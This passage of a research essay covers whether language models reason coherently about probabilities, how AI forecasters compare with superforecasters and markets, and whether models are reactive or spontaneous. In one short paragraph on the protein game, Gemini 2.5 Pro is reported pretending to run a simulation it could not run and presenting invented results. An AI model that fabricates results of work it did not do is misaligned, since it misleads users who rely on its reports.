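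In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B for probabilities of future events. They tested only whether the models' answers to related questions were consistent, not whether the forecasts were accurate. In one case, Gemini gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas region by a certain date, and an 80% probability that it would control at least 75%. These estimates are inconsistent because controlling at least 75% of the region also means controlling at least 70%, so it can't be more likely.

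A gambler could exploit these numbers by buying a bet from the model for 60 cents that pays a dollar in the first case, and selling the model a bet for 80 cents that pays a dollar in the second. The gambler would gain at least 20 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and one exists whenever a person's probabilities break the basic rules of probability.

The researchers tried 30 scenarios covering nested events like this one, events and their opposites, and different wordings of the same event. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the judgements were inconsistent for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

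Having the earlier answer in the text helps because the model can calculate from it. If the text gives a 50% chance that a Democrat will win an election, the model can subtract that from 100% to get the chance that someone else will. In a separate chat, it has to produce a new estimate, and nothing makes that estimate consistent with the first. The models can evidently apply the rules of probability, but they don't answer different questions from one stored set of estimates.

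The figures for separate chats probably overstate the inconsistency. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so even two identical questions could produce different numbers, and they counted any difference between two wordings as a violation. Averaging many answers to each question would show how much of the inconsistency is random. Within a chat, a model that adjusts every later answer to match a poor first estimate will be consistent but wrong.

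### What reasoning repairs

Most of these tests required an immediate answer. Filbry and colleagues also measured how much models improve when they can reason first. They invented worlds of fictional proteins, each with stated probabilities for the results of various experiments. A model chose experiments, saw the results and gave the probability of each of eight proteins. The researchers compared its answers with exact Bayesian calculations over 40 runs of six experiments each.

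They also used 20 Questions, in which a model has to identify an animal. The researchers asked the model how well an animal fitted each question and answer separately, then combined these judgements by Bayes' rule. They used the result as the standard for assessing the model's judgement of how well the animal fitted the whole history.

Without reasoning, none of the five models tested updated its probabilities accurately in either game. By the end, each model's average probability for the correct answer was more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian player that chose its own experiments or questions. Stronger models often identified the most likely protein but gave it the wrong probability. In one example with four proteins, Gemma 4 31B gave the leading candidate a probability of 0.643, when the correct value was 0.967.

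With reasoning on, the same model wrote out the probability of the result for each protein, applied Bayes' rule and got exactly 0.967. Across the full protein runs, modern reasoning models stayed close to the correct probabilities no matter how many experiments had come before. The remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes or from reaching the output limit before finishing. In 20 Questions, Gemma remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The models also tended to recheck correct answers for thousands of tokens, much like the models that kept writing after their answer had stopped changing.

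Reasoning was not enough when the probabilities had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly recognised that it needed a simulation, which draws many random samples and counts the results. It had no way to run one, but continued as if it had and reported invented results. When the researchers let it write and run code, it wrote a correct simulation. The table shows its probabilities for four proteins after two experiments:

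| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code | Reference calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.102 | 0.372 | 0.360 |
| Glycorectin | 0.008 | 0.214 | 0.216 |
| Luminase | 0.043 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.847 | 0.266 | 0.261 |

Sobotka and colleagues found a smaller benefit from reasoning. The stated estimates of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could both reason before answering, still became less coherent over the rounds of a matrix game, but more slowly than those of the other models. The difference in how the two studies measure error helps reconcile their results. If the correct probability is 0.999 and a model states 0.99, the error is very small on the protein study's measure, but the log-odds are off by 2.3, more than three times the change from seeing A in the opening example. A model that rounds its answers near certainty will therefore do well on the protein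 study's measure but badly on one based on log-odds.

### Training models to update

Developers can also train a model to update its estimates better without writing out the calculation. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Qiu and colleagues trained language models on the behaviour of an assistant that follows Bayes' rule. According to Samanta and colleagues, this improved the models' recommendations over several rounds of interaction with a user, but the evaluation mainly measured how often a model made the same choices as the Bayesian assistant. Agreement on choices is weaker evidence than agreement on probabilities, because quite different estimates can lead to the same choice, as in the matrix games.

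Kim and colleagues trained for consistency instead. In their method, a model answers the same question repeatedly, and training moves its early probabilities towards the later ones, which have stopped drifting. The training doesn't use correct answers. It greatly reduced the drift in both of their models, including on two question sets they had not used for training.

It also made Llama's confidence more realistic in some respects. On CommonsenseQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.107 with ordinary questioning to 0.067 when the trained model was given five starting answers, while accuracy stayed about the same, at 77.0%. But giving the untrained model five starting answers reduced its drift and widened the gap to 0.197. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be consistent with itself and still be badly calibrated.

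### An estimate kept or worked out again

A model that gives a good estimate at round 12 may have kept and revised its estimate from round 11, or it may have calculated a new one from the record of all 12 rounds. Bayes' rule gives the same result either way, so none of the coherence tests can distinguish the two methods.

A transformer can recompute an estimate more easily than carry it forward, because attention gives it access to every earlier round at every step. It can also revise an estimate only a limited number of times within its activations. Only written tokens carry information from the top layer back to the bottom, so each unwritten revision has to happen at least one layer above the last. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and the opponent's type becomes readable at around layer 30, which leaves layers for at most about 50 revisions, and far fewer if each takes several layers. After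 that, the model has to go back to the earlier rounds or rely on something it has written down.

Llama's activations also suggest that it uses the record of individual moves. In round 15 of the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues could still decode the opponent's earlier actions from them, most easily the first and most recent actions and least easily those in the middle. The opponent's first action also accounted for more of the variation in the activations than the opponent's type did. A player with an up-to-date estimate can forget the evidence behind it, like the observer of the coin with two hidden states, so a model that relied on a stored estimate would have little need to carry so much of the history. But a model can keep both, so these results don't rule out a stored estimate.

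A model that depended on its estimates from earlier turns should perform differently when it receives all the evidence at once. Samanta and colleagues compared coin flips that arrived one per message with the same flips listed in a single new prompt. The larger models gave similar estimates in both cases. The smaller models' estimates differed more, but the differences don't suggest that they benefited from earlier estimates. Qwen 3B's average error was 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten per message and 18.2 with all 100 together.

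The successes with reasoning don't require a stored estimate either. In the protein game, each prompt contained the original probabilities and every result so far, so the model could redo the calculation from scratch each time. In another test with 20 Questions, Filbry and colleagues told three reasoning models to list, before each new question, animals that fitted all the previous answers. The models did about as well as a program that kept the list of candidates for them.

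A direct test would be to let a model play ten rounds, then block its attention to everything in those rounds except the final token. If the model had been keeping an estimate at that token, its later predictions should still reflect the first ten rounds. If it had been rereading the earlier rounds to make each prediction, its predictions should get much worse. The result would also be evidence about whether a model can hold a secret choice between turns without writing it down.

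A model can keep an estimate more dependably in text. Once it has written "75%", every later token can use that number from the first layer, so the limit on revisions no longer applies. This made the answers in a single chat consistent. But a written estimate records only what the words express. In the film-rating task, the researchers entered the model's latest guess, such as "Profile 2", as its reply after each rating. That reply doesn't show whether the model gave the profile 55% or 95%.

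A model's own replies can also distort its later estimates. BayesBench includes 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models were either given the facts in order to read, or had a conversation with a simulated poster who revealed them, replying after each message. In conversation, they gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault, especially early on. In one case, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the poster apologised and Llama 3B replied that there was nothing to feel guilty about. Its later estimates were then based on text that included this reassurance.

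The comparison changes both the poster's messages and the model's replies, so it can't show how much of the bias came from the replies. Larger models reduced the bias as clearer evidence arrived. For most models, the effect on the final verdicts was small once the researchers gave equal weight to posters who were at fault and those who weren't. In a similar comparison on medical triage, with patients who reported accurately, conversation lowered the final probability of the correct urgency level by 5 to 17 percentage points in five of the seven models. The two largest models gave about the same estimates either way.

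## Do models forecast real events by weighing evidence?

To predict a real event, such as whether a government will fall by March, a forecaster has to find evidence, judge how much each piece matters and settle on a probability, which is what most people mean by deliberate prediction. Nobody can calculate the right probability, as researchers often can for a card game or a simulated medical case, where they also know the right answer. A model also can't have memorised the outcome of an event that happened after its training data was collected.

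### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 60%, and only the first one happens:

[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.163

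Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and perfect foresight scores 0. Some researchers convert the score to the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a constant 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The three forecasts above have an index of 59.6.

Forecasters do best under this rule by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and states p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

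A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't require insight. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Accurate forecasters can also be poorly calibrated. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent models on 287 questions, using only news published before July 1, 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 came within one point of GPT-6 Astra on the Brier Index, but the average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.110, compared with 0.058 for Astra.

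### How models compare with people

In 2024 Halawi and colleagues built a system that retrieved news and reasoned about it in writing, and its accuracy came close to that of the combined forecast of competitive human forecasters. The benchmark ForecastBench has tracked progress since then. It takes "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and generates "dataset" questions from databases, such as whether a share price will be higher in a month. It compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.

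In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The median public forecast had fallen from 2nd place to 22nd within a year. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that Cassi's system ranked above superforecasters on market questions.

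The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to compare scores on different questions by adjusting for difficulty. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters object that each adjustment adds uncertainty, and that with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but these objections are reasonable.

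Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids this problem by giving professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, its professionals beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26 by summer, which is far too small to be significant. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading a separate Metaculus contest, the 2026 Summer Cup, on August 20.

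The best AI systems are therefore about level with expert forecasters. Most are specialised systems built around language models. Cassi's, for example, generates sub-questions, searches for news and filters it. It then collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before it produces the final number. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind.

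### Good scores that take little weighing

A system can forecast well without weighing much evidence. In *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, Louis Wang (2026) tested a simple program on ForecastBench questions. To forecast whether an economic series will be higher in 30 days, the program counts how often the series rose over earlier 30-day periods, then makes small adjustments. Its average Brier score across 16 sets of questions was 0.1841, almost the same as the 0.1839 of his best method, which chose between several forecasting routines. The similar scores show how accurate forecasts based mainly on a base rate, the past frequency of similar events, can be. They don't show that a language model's reasoning is useless, because all of the routines were fixed programs, including those that imitated research agents.

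Copying a market price can work as well as weighing evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested a program with no language model that copied the market price on market questions and used base rates on the rest. It reached a Brier Index of 69.9 on 400 questions. Murphy's forecasting agent reached 73.3, but its lead on market questions alone was within the margin of error. Earlier systems from Cassi and xAI did not significantly beat the simple program overall. All these systems could see the market price.

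Models can also slightly improve an existing forecast. On 4,974 questions, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) found that the best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, worse than the 0.0757 of a calibrated outside forecast. Combining the two lowered the score to 0.0732.

Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, so that models couldn't simply copy the price, and compared the models with the market on 54 questions. With access to other news, six models came within three points of the market's Brier Index, and the best three scored slightly higher than the market. In a larger test reported in *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), all 12 models trailed the market. Those models were older, and the test favoured actively traded questions, where prices should be most reliable. The newest models may have caught up with the market, but 54 questions are too few to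 be sure.

Tests on past events can also leak the answer. A web page may have changed since its publication date, and a search engine may rank a page highly because later events made it popular. Wang and colleagues had a separate model check the date of each page's content without seeing the question, and it withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. Searching an offline archive of material from before the forecast date still provided about four fifths of the benefit of retrieval, so leaks can't explain most of that benefit.

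### What retrieval, averaging and training add

Retrieval raised the Brier Index of all eight models that Wang and colleagues tested, by 3.4 points on average. GPT-6 Astra rose from 54.3 to 58.4. Models that read more pages gained more, but a model's accuracy without retrieval was almost unrelated to its gain. These gains are weak evidence about whether models deliberate, because better information improves a forecast even if the model weighs it no better than before.

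Retrieval moved the models' forecasts from worse than a coin flip to better on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11. In one case that the researchers traced, some models trusted a specific rumour on social media over a newer official statement. In another, they applied one coin's production timeline to a different coin. When published box-office forecasts all overestimated a film's opening, the models treated the few dissenting forecasts as unlikely extremes. In these cases, the models had evidence but misjudged how reliable or relevant it was.

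Averaging several runs also improves accuracy, for a purely arithmetical reason. For any set of forecasts of the same event,

average Brier score of the runs = Brier score of their average + variance of the runs

If two runs forecast an event at 50% and 90% and it happens, their Brier scores (lower is better) average 0.13. Their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09, and the difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts. Averaging therefore improves on the runs' mean score whenever they disagree, whether or not any of them involved careful thought. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), averaging ten runs of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 lowered its Brier score by 6.6%. Murphy also tried having another model read the reasoning from every run and combine them, but this worked worse than a simple average.

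Developers can also train models on questions whose outcomes are known. In reinforcement learning, a reward based only on correctness treats confident and cautious mistakes the same, so it can make a model more accurate but worse calibrated. Adding the Brier score to the reward addresses this because the expected reward is then highest when the model states realistic probabilities. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that a small model trained for forecasting by reinforcement learning was overconfident.

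Training can improve forecasts by changing how much a model searches. Ye and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger model's research on 1,028 past events. They measured forecast error with a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors over all possible answers. Giving every answer equal probability scored 0.771. Training lowered the model's score from 0.924 to 0.749, but it also raised the number of searches and other tool calls per forecast from 1.4 to 3.7. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better judgement.

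### Does reasoning help when the evidence stays the same?

The cleanest test of deliberation is to have a model forecast from the same evidence with and without reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* makes this comparison and finds that reasoning made forecasts only slightly more accurate. The comparison used a single 32-billion-parameter model, so reasoning may help stronger models more.

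Other comparisons change the evidence along with the reasoning. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a GPT-5.4 agent's forecasts on 90 questions were much worse at low reasoning effort. But the agent can also search more at higher effort, so better evidence may explain some of the difference.

After each search, Murphy's agent writes a short summary that gives a probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. Adding this summary to an otherwise identical agent raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but had no clear effect for GPT-5.4. The summary may help a model weigh the evidence, or it may just help the model choose better searches.

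In another experiment, Murphy did hold the evidence fixed. He replayed the same search results for 80 questions and compared the agent's own probabilities with an explicit version of Bayes' rule:

new log-odds = starting log-odds + α Σ log [(r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5)]

The sum has one term for each search result. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen (r₁) and if it weren't (r₀). The factor α reduces double counting when several results contain the same information. With α at 0.35, a result with r₁ = 7 and r₀ = 4 would move an estimate from 50% to about 54%.

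The starting estimates alone had a Brier Index of 63.1. The best version of the formula reached 65.7. The agent's own judgement reached 70.4, even though Murphy had chosen the formula's α to suit these questions. The model therefore got more from the evidence by judging it as a whole than by rating it piece by piece. The agent could still be Bayesian in principle, because the ratings were only rough substitutes for the probabilities used in Bayes' rule.

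In one example of what weighing evidence can look like, an agent forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. In one run, it started at 50% and dropped to 5% after finding that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% when it learned of President Trump's executive order and the change on Google Maps. It kept that estimate through several inconclusive searches, then submitted 28% because WorldAtlas used fixed map images that someone would have to edit by hand. WorldAtlas did not display the name before the deadline.

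Murphy attributes the final drop to the agent combining concerns it had already come across, without a new search result. If that's right, the agent's forecast changed when it reconsidered how much its existing evidence for both outcomes mattered. The other four runs missed the point about fixed images, and the average forecast was 57%. One run in five is weak evidence that the agent can do this reliably, and Murphy didn't test whether the written concern caused the drop.

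### Do related forecasts fit together?

A forecaster with a single picture of the future should give compatible answers to related questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured violations by the profit that a trader could guarantee from them. If F(P) is the forecast for an event and F(¬P) the forecast for its negation, the profit is

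−2 log [√(F(P)(1 − F(¬P))) + √((1 − F(P))F(¬P))]

Forecasts of 60% and 40% yield zero profit because they total 100%. If the model gives 60% to both outcomes, the profit is 0.041. The same error in the total yields more profit when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%. For example, forecasts of 1% and 89% total 90%, as do forecasts of 50% and 40%, but the first pair yields more than five times the profit.

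Yuan and colleagues found that their GPT-5.1 forecaster, which could search for news, committed large violations of the rules of probability. Its probabilities for an event and its negation should have summed to 100%, but the average squared error was 0.047, equivalent to missing that total by about 22 percentage points. The forecaster also sometimes gave a candidate a higher probability of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%.

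Roughly half of the inconsistency in the model's forecasts seems to be systematic rather than random. Averaging ten independent runs should remove about 90% of the squared error that comes from random variation, but it removed only 42% of the violations on questions whose answers should add up to 100%. The model apparently judges the same event differently depending on how the question frames it.

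Making forecasts consistent does not by itself make them accurate. When Yuan and colleagues asked an untrained model to reconcile related forecasts, the forecasts became perfectly consistent, but the Brier score got 4.0% worse. They then trained a model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and used the probability it gave to the token "yes" as the new forecast. This reduced violations by 83 to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The reasoning contained both the forecaster's arguments and the evidence it had found, so either could account for the difference.

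Conditional forecasts should also be consistent with each other. The probability of a stock market crash should equal the average of its probability if the Democrats win the next election and its probability if they lose, weighted by how likely each result is. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the field's remaining challenges.

### Revising a forecast as news arrives

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* compared models' forecast revisions with those of human forecasters on Metaculus, using 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. The six models had at most 8 billion parameters. The best one matched the direction of the human change (up, down or none) only 35% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the models changed their forecasts too little. The larger models tended to do worse when given all the news so far instead of only the latest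 item.

The method probably exaggerates the gap between models and people. The models answered on a 10-point scale, so they couldn't express a move from 60% to 65%, yet the researchers counted even the smallest human change. When the researchers asked only which way the forecast should move, the best model matched the human direction 49% of the time. The researchers also paired news with human revisions automatically, so people may sometimes have been reacting to something other than the paired news.

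Ye and colleagues had larger models forecast each of 230 events on several dates during its lifetime, with access to the news up to each date. Their average Brier score, calculated across all possible answers and where lower is better, improved from 0.670 early in an event's lifetime to 0.606 towards its end. Without access to news, it stayed near 0.769. The gains were also much larger when more new evidence had appeared since the previous forecast, as expected if the models respond to evidence.

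Over the same period, the market's score improved from 0.597 to 0.438, more than twice as much. This fits the view that models under-react to news, though traders may have had information that wasn't in the news archive.

To test the effect of earlier forecasts, Ye and colleagues let the models keep a notebook of their previous assessment from one date to the next. A model that anchored on its earlier forecast should have improved less. With the notebook, the average went from 0.671 to 0.612, almost the same improvement as without it. Anchoring therefore did little harm on average, although it may have affected individual forecasts. The notebook mainly saved money, because the models repeated less of their research.

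A written summary may be enough to replace the full history. In an exploratory test, Murphy's agent did at least as well when it kept only its latest summary and search result as when it kept everything. With only these to work from, each new forecast could build on the estimate stored in the summary, which is hard to show when a model can reread its full history.

### Which evidence changed the forecast?

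Removing evidence gives a more direct test of what a forecast depends on. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* removed articles from an 8-billion-parameter model's prompt and compared its new forecast and reasoning with the originals. When removing an article had a large effect on the forecast, the written reasoning did not change to match in 23% of cases. The size of the effect on the forecast correlated only 0.22 with the change in the reasoning, compared with 0.57 for probes on the model's activations. The probes also predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases.

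When the researchers added a fabricated article instead, the model's text omitted the article's influence only 2.9% of the time. The text therefore usually acknowledges planted, misleading evidence, but it less reliably shows which ordinary evidence influenced a forecast.

These experiments show that evidence influences the forecast, which accuracy alone can't establish. But a learned formula that adds a fixed amount for each article would also change its forecast when one is removed. Removing articles both singly and in pairs would be a better test. If two articles report the same fact, a model that weighs them together should barely change its forecast when one is removed, but change it substantially when both are.

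## In what sense are language models reactive and not spontaneous?

Every model in the forecasting experiments made a forecast because someone had sent it a question. People who call language models reactive often mean this, and not that the models fail to weigh evidence. The word "reactive" has two opposites, "deliberate" and "spontaneous". Spontaneous activity starts or continues without an external trigger, or takes a course that present stimuli don't fix. The two properties can occur in any combination:

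| | Acts only when something triggers it | Starts or continues by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't deliberate** | A thermostat, which turns on the heating when the room gets cold | A heart, whose pacemaker cells keep it beating without a signal from outside |
| **Deliberates** | Leela Chess Zero, which compares hundreds of continuations when it receives a position | A person on a quiet walk who starts to wonder whether to change jobs |

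The rows follow Sourbut's definition, under which a system deliberates if it weighs several candidates. Judging by the evidence on written reasoning, language models belong in the bottom row for some tasks and the top row for others. Which column they belong in depends on what "not spontaneous" means.

### Three claims about spontaneity

People conflate at least three claims when they call language models reactive: that a model computes only when it receives input, that it is inactive between inputs, and that its current input determines its output. The third claim is the strongest.

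One of these claims can be true of a machine while another is false. Some chess programs need someone to start the game but keep searching while the opponent thinks. A slot machine is idle until someone pulls the lever, but the pull doesn't determine which symbols come up.

The claim that language models need input is the easiest to defend. A forward pass is arithmetic on the vectors for a series of tokens, so without tokens there is nothing to calculate, and further training can't change this. But the input doesn't have to come from a person or be about anything. A model trained only to predict text can start from just the marker for the beginning of a document, and the rest of its input is then its own output. It might write a news story or a recipe, and with sampling it will probably write something else the next time.

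### Nothing happens between messages

In a blog post, *When it Comes to AI*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that a deployed language model has "no spontaneous or ongoing computation". He was responding to the biologist Bret Weinstein, who had compared language models to babies that run little experiments to find out what to say to get what they want. Newport objects that a network stops changing once its training ends, and that the same fixed network produces every word of every reply.

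The way companies run chatbots supports him. Between a reply and the user's next message, the network does no work on the conversation. Only the text remains, and perhaps a cache of activations, which adds no information to the text. If one user answers a message after a second and another gives the same answer to the same message after a year, the model computes the same probabilities for both, unless the text includes the date. A person would have forgotten something in that year or thought of a better reply.

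Newport also goes too far in saying that a deployed model doesn't plan and has no updatable model of its world. Claude 3.5 Haiku had candidate rhymes ready before it began a line of verse. Llama's estimate of an average changed with the numbers in its prompt, although its weights stayed the same. A model also stops computing only between replies, and the run that produced the Aaronson-Ambainis proof lasted for days. One of Newport's readers similarly objected that agents run the same token predictors inside a feedback loop.

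The writer Gwern Branwen considers this inactivity a handicap. *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) asks why language models that knew so much had not yet made a major discovery. Branwen suggests that this is because, unlike people, they don't learn from experience after training or keep thinking when they have nothing to do. The human brain has a default mode network, a set of regions that becomes active when a person isn't concentrating on a task. Branwen links it to thoughts that arrive unprompted, such as a clever retort hours too late or, very rarely, a brilliant idea.

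Branwen sketches a program that would give a language model something similar. It picks two facts at random from a store and has a model look for a connection that isn't obvious. A critic model then scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds good ideas to the store, so it can combine them with everything else there. Branwen thinks this could work because recognising a good idea is easier than having one.

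The process would be expensive because nearly all the combinations are useless. A store of 1,000 facts contains 499,500 pairs, and each new idea adds at least 1,000 more. Branwen roughly estimates, based on the human case, that daydreaming would make a model at most 20 times as expensive to use.

Branwen started from the puzzle of why AI systems hadn't made major discoveries. They have since made some, so models evidently don't need to daydream to find something new when someone gives them a problem. A daydreaming loop might still come up with questions that nobody had thought to ask.

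A system with such a loop would belong in the same cell of the table as the person on the walk. It would choose its own subjects, and its critic would select among candidates. But the network inside it would still only respond to prompts, and a few lines of ordinary code would choose the subjects and send them to it. The whole system could therefore be spontaneous even though the network isn't.

### Descartes' test and the prompt

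The claim that stimuli fix a machine's output is much older than computers. In 1637 René Descartes argued that a machine might utter words when someone touched it, but could never arrange them in enough different ways to reply sensibly to whatever people said. He took the ability to reply this way as evidence of a mind. In the twentieth century, the linguist Noam Chomsky revived the idea as the "creative aspect of language use". He argued that people's speech is at once free of control by stimuli, unlimited in variety and appropriate to the situation.

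Language models now reply sensibly to almost anything, so Descartes seems to have been wrong that no machine could. *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism* (2023) lists three possible responses. One can insist that machine-generated language will always differ from human language in some vital respect, accept that machines can think as people do, or specify what a machine that produces language still lacks.

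Vincent Carchidi, an independent researcher, attempts the last of these in *Creative Minds Like Ours* (2024). On his account, stimuli elicit what people say but don't cause it. He relies on Chomsky's criticism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain speech as a set of responses to stimuli. Someone who sees a red chair might say "red" or "chair", and Skinner could attribute the first word to the colour and the second to the object. But he couldn't know which stimulus controlled the response until the person had spoken, so he couldn't use his explanation to predict what they would say.

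Carchidi argues that language models are different because an observer can identify the stimulus in advance. It is the prompt, plus any instructions the developers have added. The model will respond with a likely continuation of the prompt. It won't withhold an answer or start a conversation unless instructed to.

*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* (Carchidi, 2026) distinguishes productivity, the ability to produce new structures, from creativity, the free and appropriate use of that ability. An OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős shows how productive models have become. Carchidi considers the disproof a response to an input, and would even if the model had understood that the disproof was correct.

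Carchidi makes the same argument about agents, which are programs that let a model take actions as well as write. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, gathers information, acts and checks the results in a loop. The loop begins with a user's request and ends once the results check out and the user adds nothing more. Carchidi also cites a catalogue of 18 agent designs and finds that the agent serves human goals in every one, even when it has to anticipate those goals.

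Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, looks like a better counterexample because agents wrote more than 120,000 posts there within days, and some discussed forming unions or founding a religion. But Carchidi points out that people had to register their agents and direct them to post on particular subjects. A message called a heartbeat then prompted the agents at set intervals.

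These examples show that something outside an agent prompts it to act, but not that the same thing determines what it writes. Carchidi needs to show both. He applies a stricter standard to models than to people, because with people he distinguishes eliciting a remark from causing it. A heartbeat message that is the same every time seems only to elicit a post, since nobody could predict the post from it. The owner's instructions narrow the subject of the post, but a friend's question about your weekend also narrows the subject of your reply.

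A model also does not have to answer. A forward pass always produces a distribution over tokens, but one of a chatbot's tokens ends the response, so the response can be empty.

### How closely does the output depend on the prompt?

Random sampling also makes the output depend less on the prompt. Suppose a model gives the most likely token a probability of 90% at every step of a 100-token reply. The chance that the reply contains only the most likely tokens is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Any less likely token that is sampled becomes part of the input for every later token, which is why Smolin and Wilder's models gave different answers after different lines of reasoning. By the end of a long chain of thought, the prompt may be a small part of the network's input.

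Carchidi replies that randomness isn't freedom. A machine that acts at random, he argues, is no more creative than one that follows orders, unless its behaviour is both independent of stimuli and appropriate in the judgement of other people. This is a fair objection to a thermostat with random noise added, but it works less well against a language model, because the sampler chooses among continuations that the network has already weighted by how well they fit the context. Many different replies to the same prompt can be appropriate. In his earlier paper, Carchidi quotes the philosopher John Collins, who says that human speakers seem to have "harnessed randomness" in a meaningful way, a description that also fits sampling from a trained network rather well.

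Carchidi considers a model's replies appropriate only in a functional sense, because developers have shaped the model to suit its users. But we can't tell how a system works just from how it acquired an ability, as Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out about training in general.

Others see language models as the best chance yet of explaining creative language use. *Large language models illuminate the mechanistic underpinnings of the creative aspect of language use* (2026), by Chandra Sripada, Andrew McInnerney and Richard Lewis, presents them as the first viable scientific models of this ability, which Chomsky thought science might never explain. The paper is a commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* on Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), which argues that linguists can learn something about human language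 from these models.

Sripada and colleagues think four mechanisms are central. Networks represent millions of features, so they can make very fine distinctions between contexts. Attention selects the relevant parts of the context, and writing one token at a time lets models produce sentences that nobody has written before. Reinforcement learning fits the language to the situation. They acknowledge that models often have trouble with irony and indirect requests, and that the most capable ones learn from internet-scale data.

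These four mechanisms help explain novelty and appropriateness. A working machine that has both is strong evidence against the view that no mechanism could produce them. But none of the four would lead a model to say something unprompted, so the commentary leaves freedom from stimuli largely unexplained. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Carchidi accepts that models produce new and useful text, and Sripada and colleagues don't show that models speak without a prompt.

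The contrast with people is also less sharp than Carchidi suggests, because people constantly receive stimuli such as light, noise, hunger and aches. If a timed message counts as the cause of an agent's post, hunger should count as the cause of a person's remark about lunch. Some human language is clearly reactive too. As one of Newport's readers observed, anyone who reads a famous song line with a word missing will think of the word whether they want to or not.

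People receive stimulation continuously, and their brains never stop responding to it, so it is hard to say which input started a particular thought. A chatbot's input arrives in separate messages, which makes the trigger obvious. The brain is constantly active, unlike a chatbot waiting for a message, but this doesn't show that human thoughts are independent of stimuli.

### Predicting and acting in a loop

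Active inference, a theory from neuroscience and cognitive science, connects prediction to action. According to the theory, a living thing constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce the difference between the prediction and what it does sense, by changing either its expectations or the world. Someone who expects a warm room and finds it cold can accept the cold or turn on the heating. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains that an active inference agent acts on its predictions, so its behaviour isn't just an immediate reaction to what it senses.

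*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models are an unusual and incomplete kind of active inference system. The paper compares training to perception, because it reduces the model's errors in predicting text, and writing to action, because the text has effects. People carry out plans that a chatbot suggests, other programs use its output, and some of its text ends up on web pages that later models learn from.

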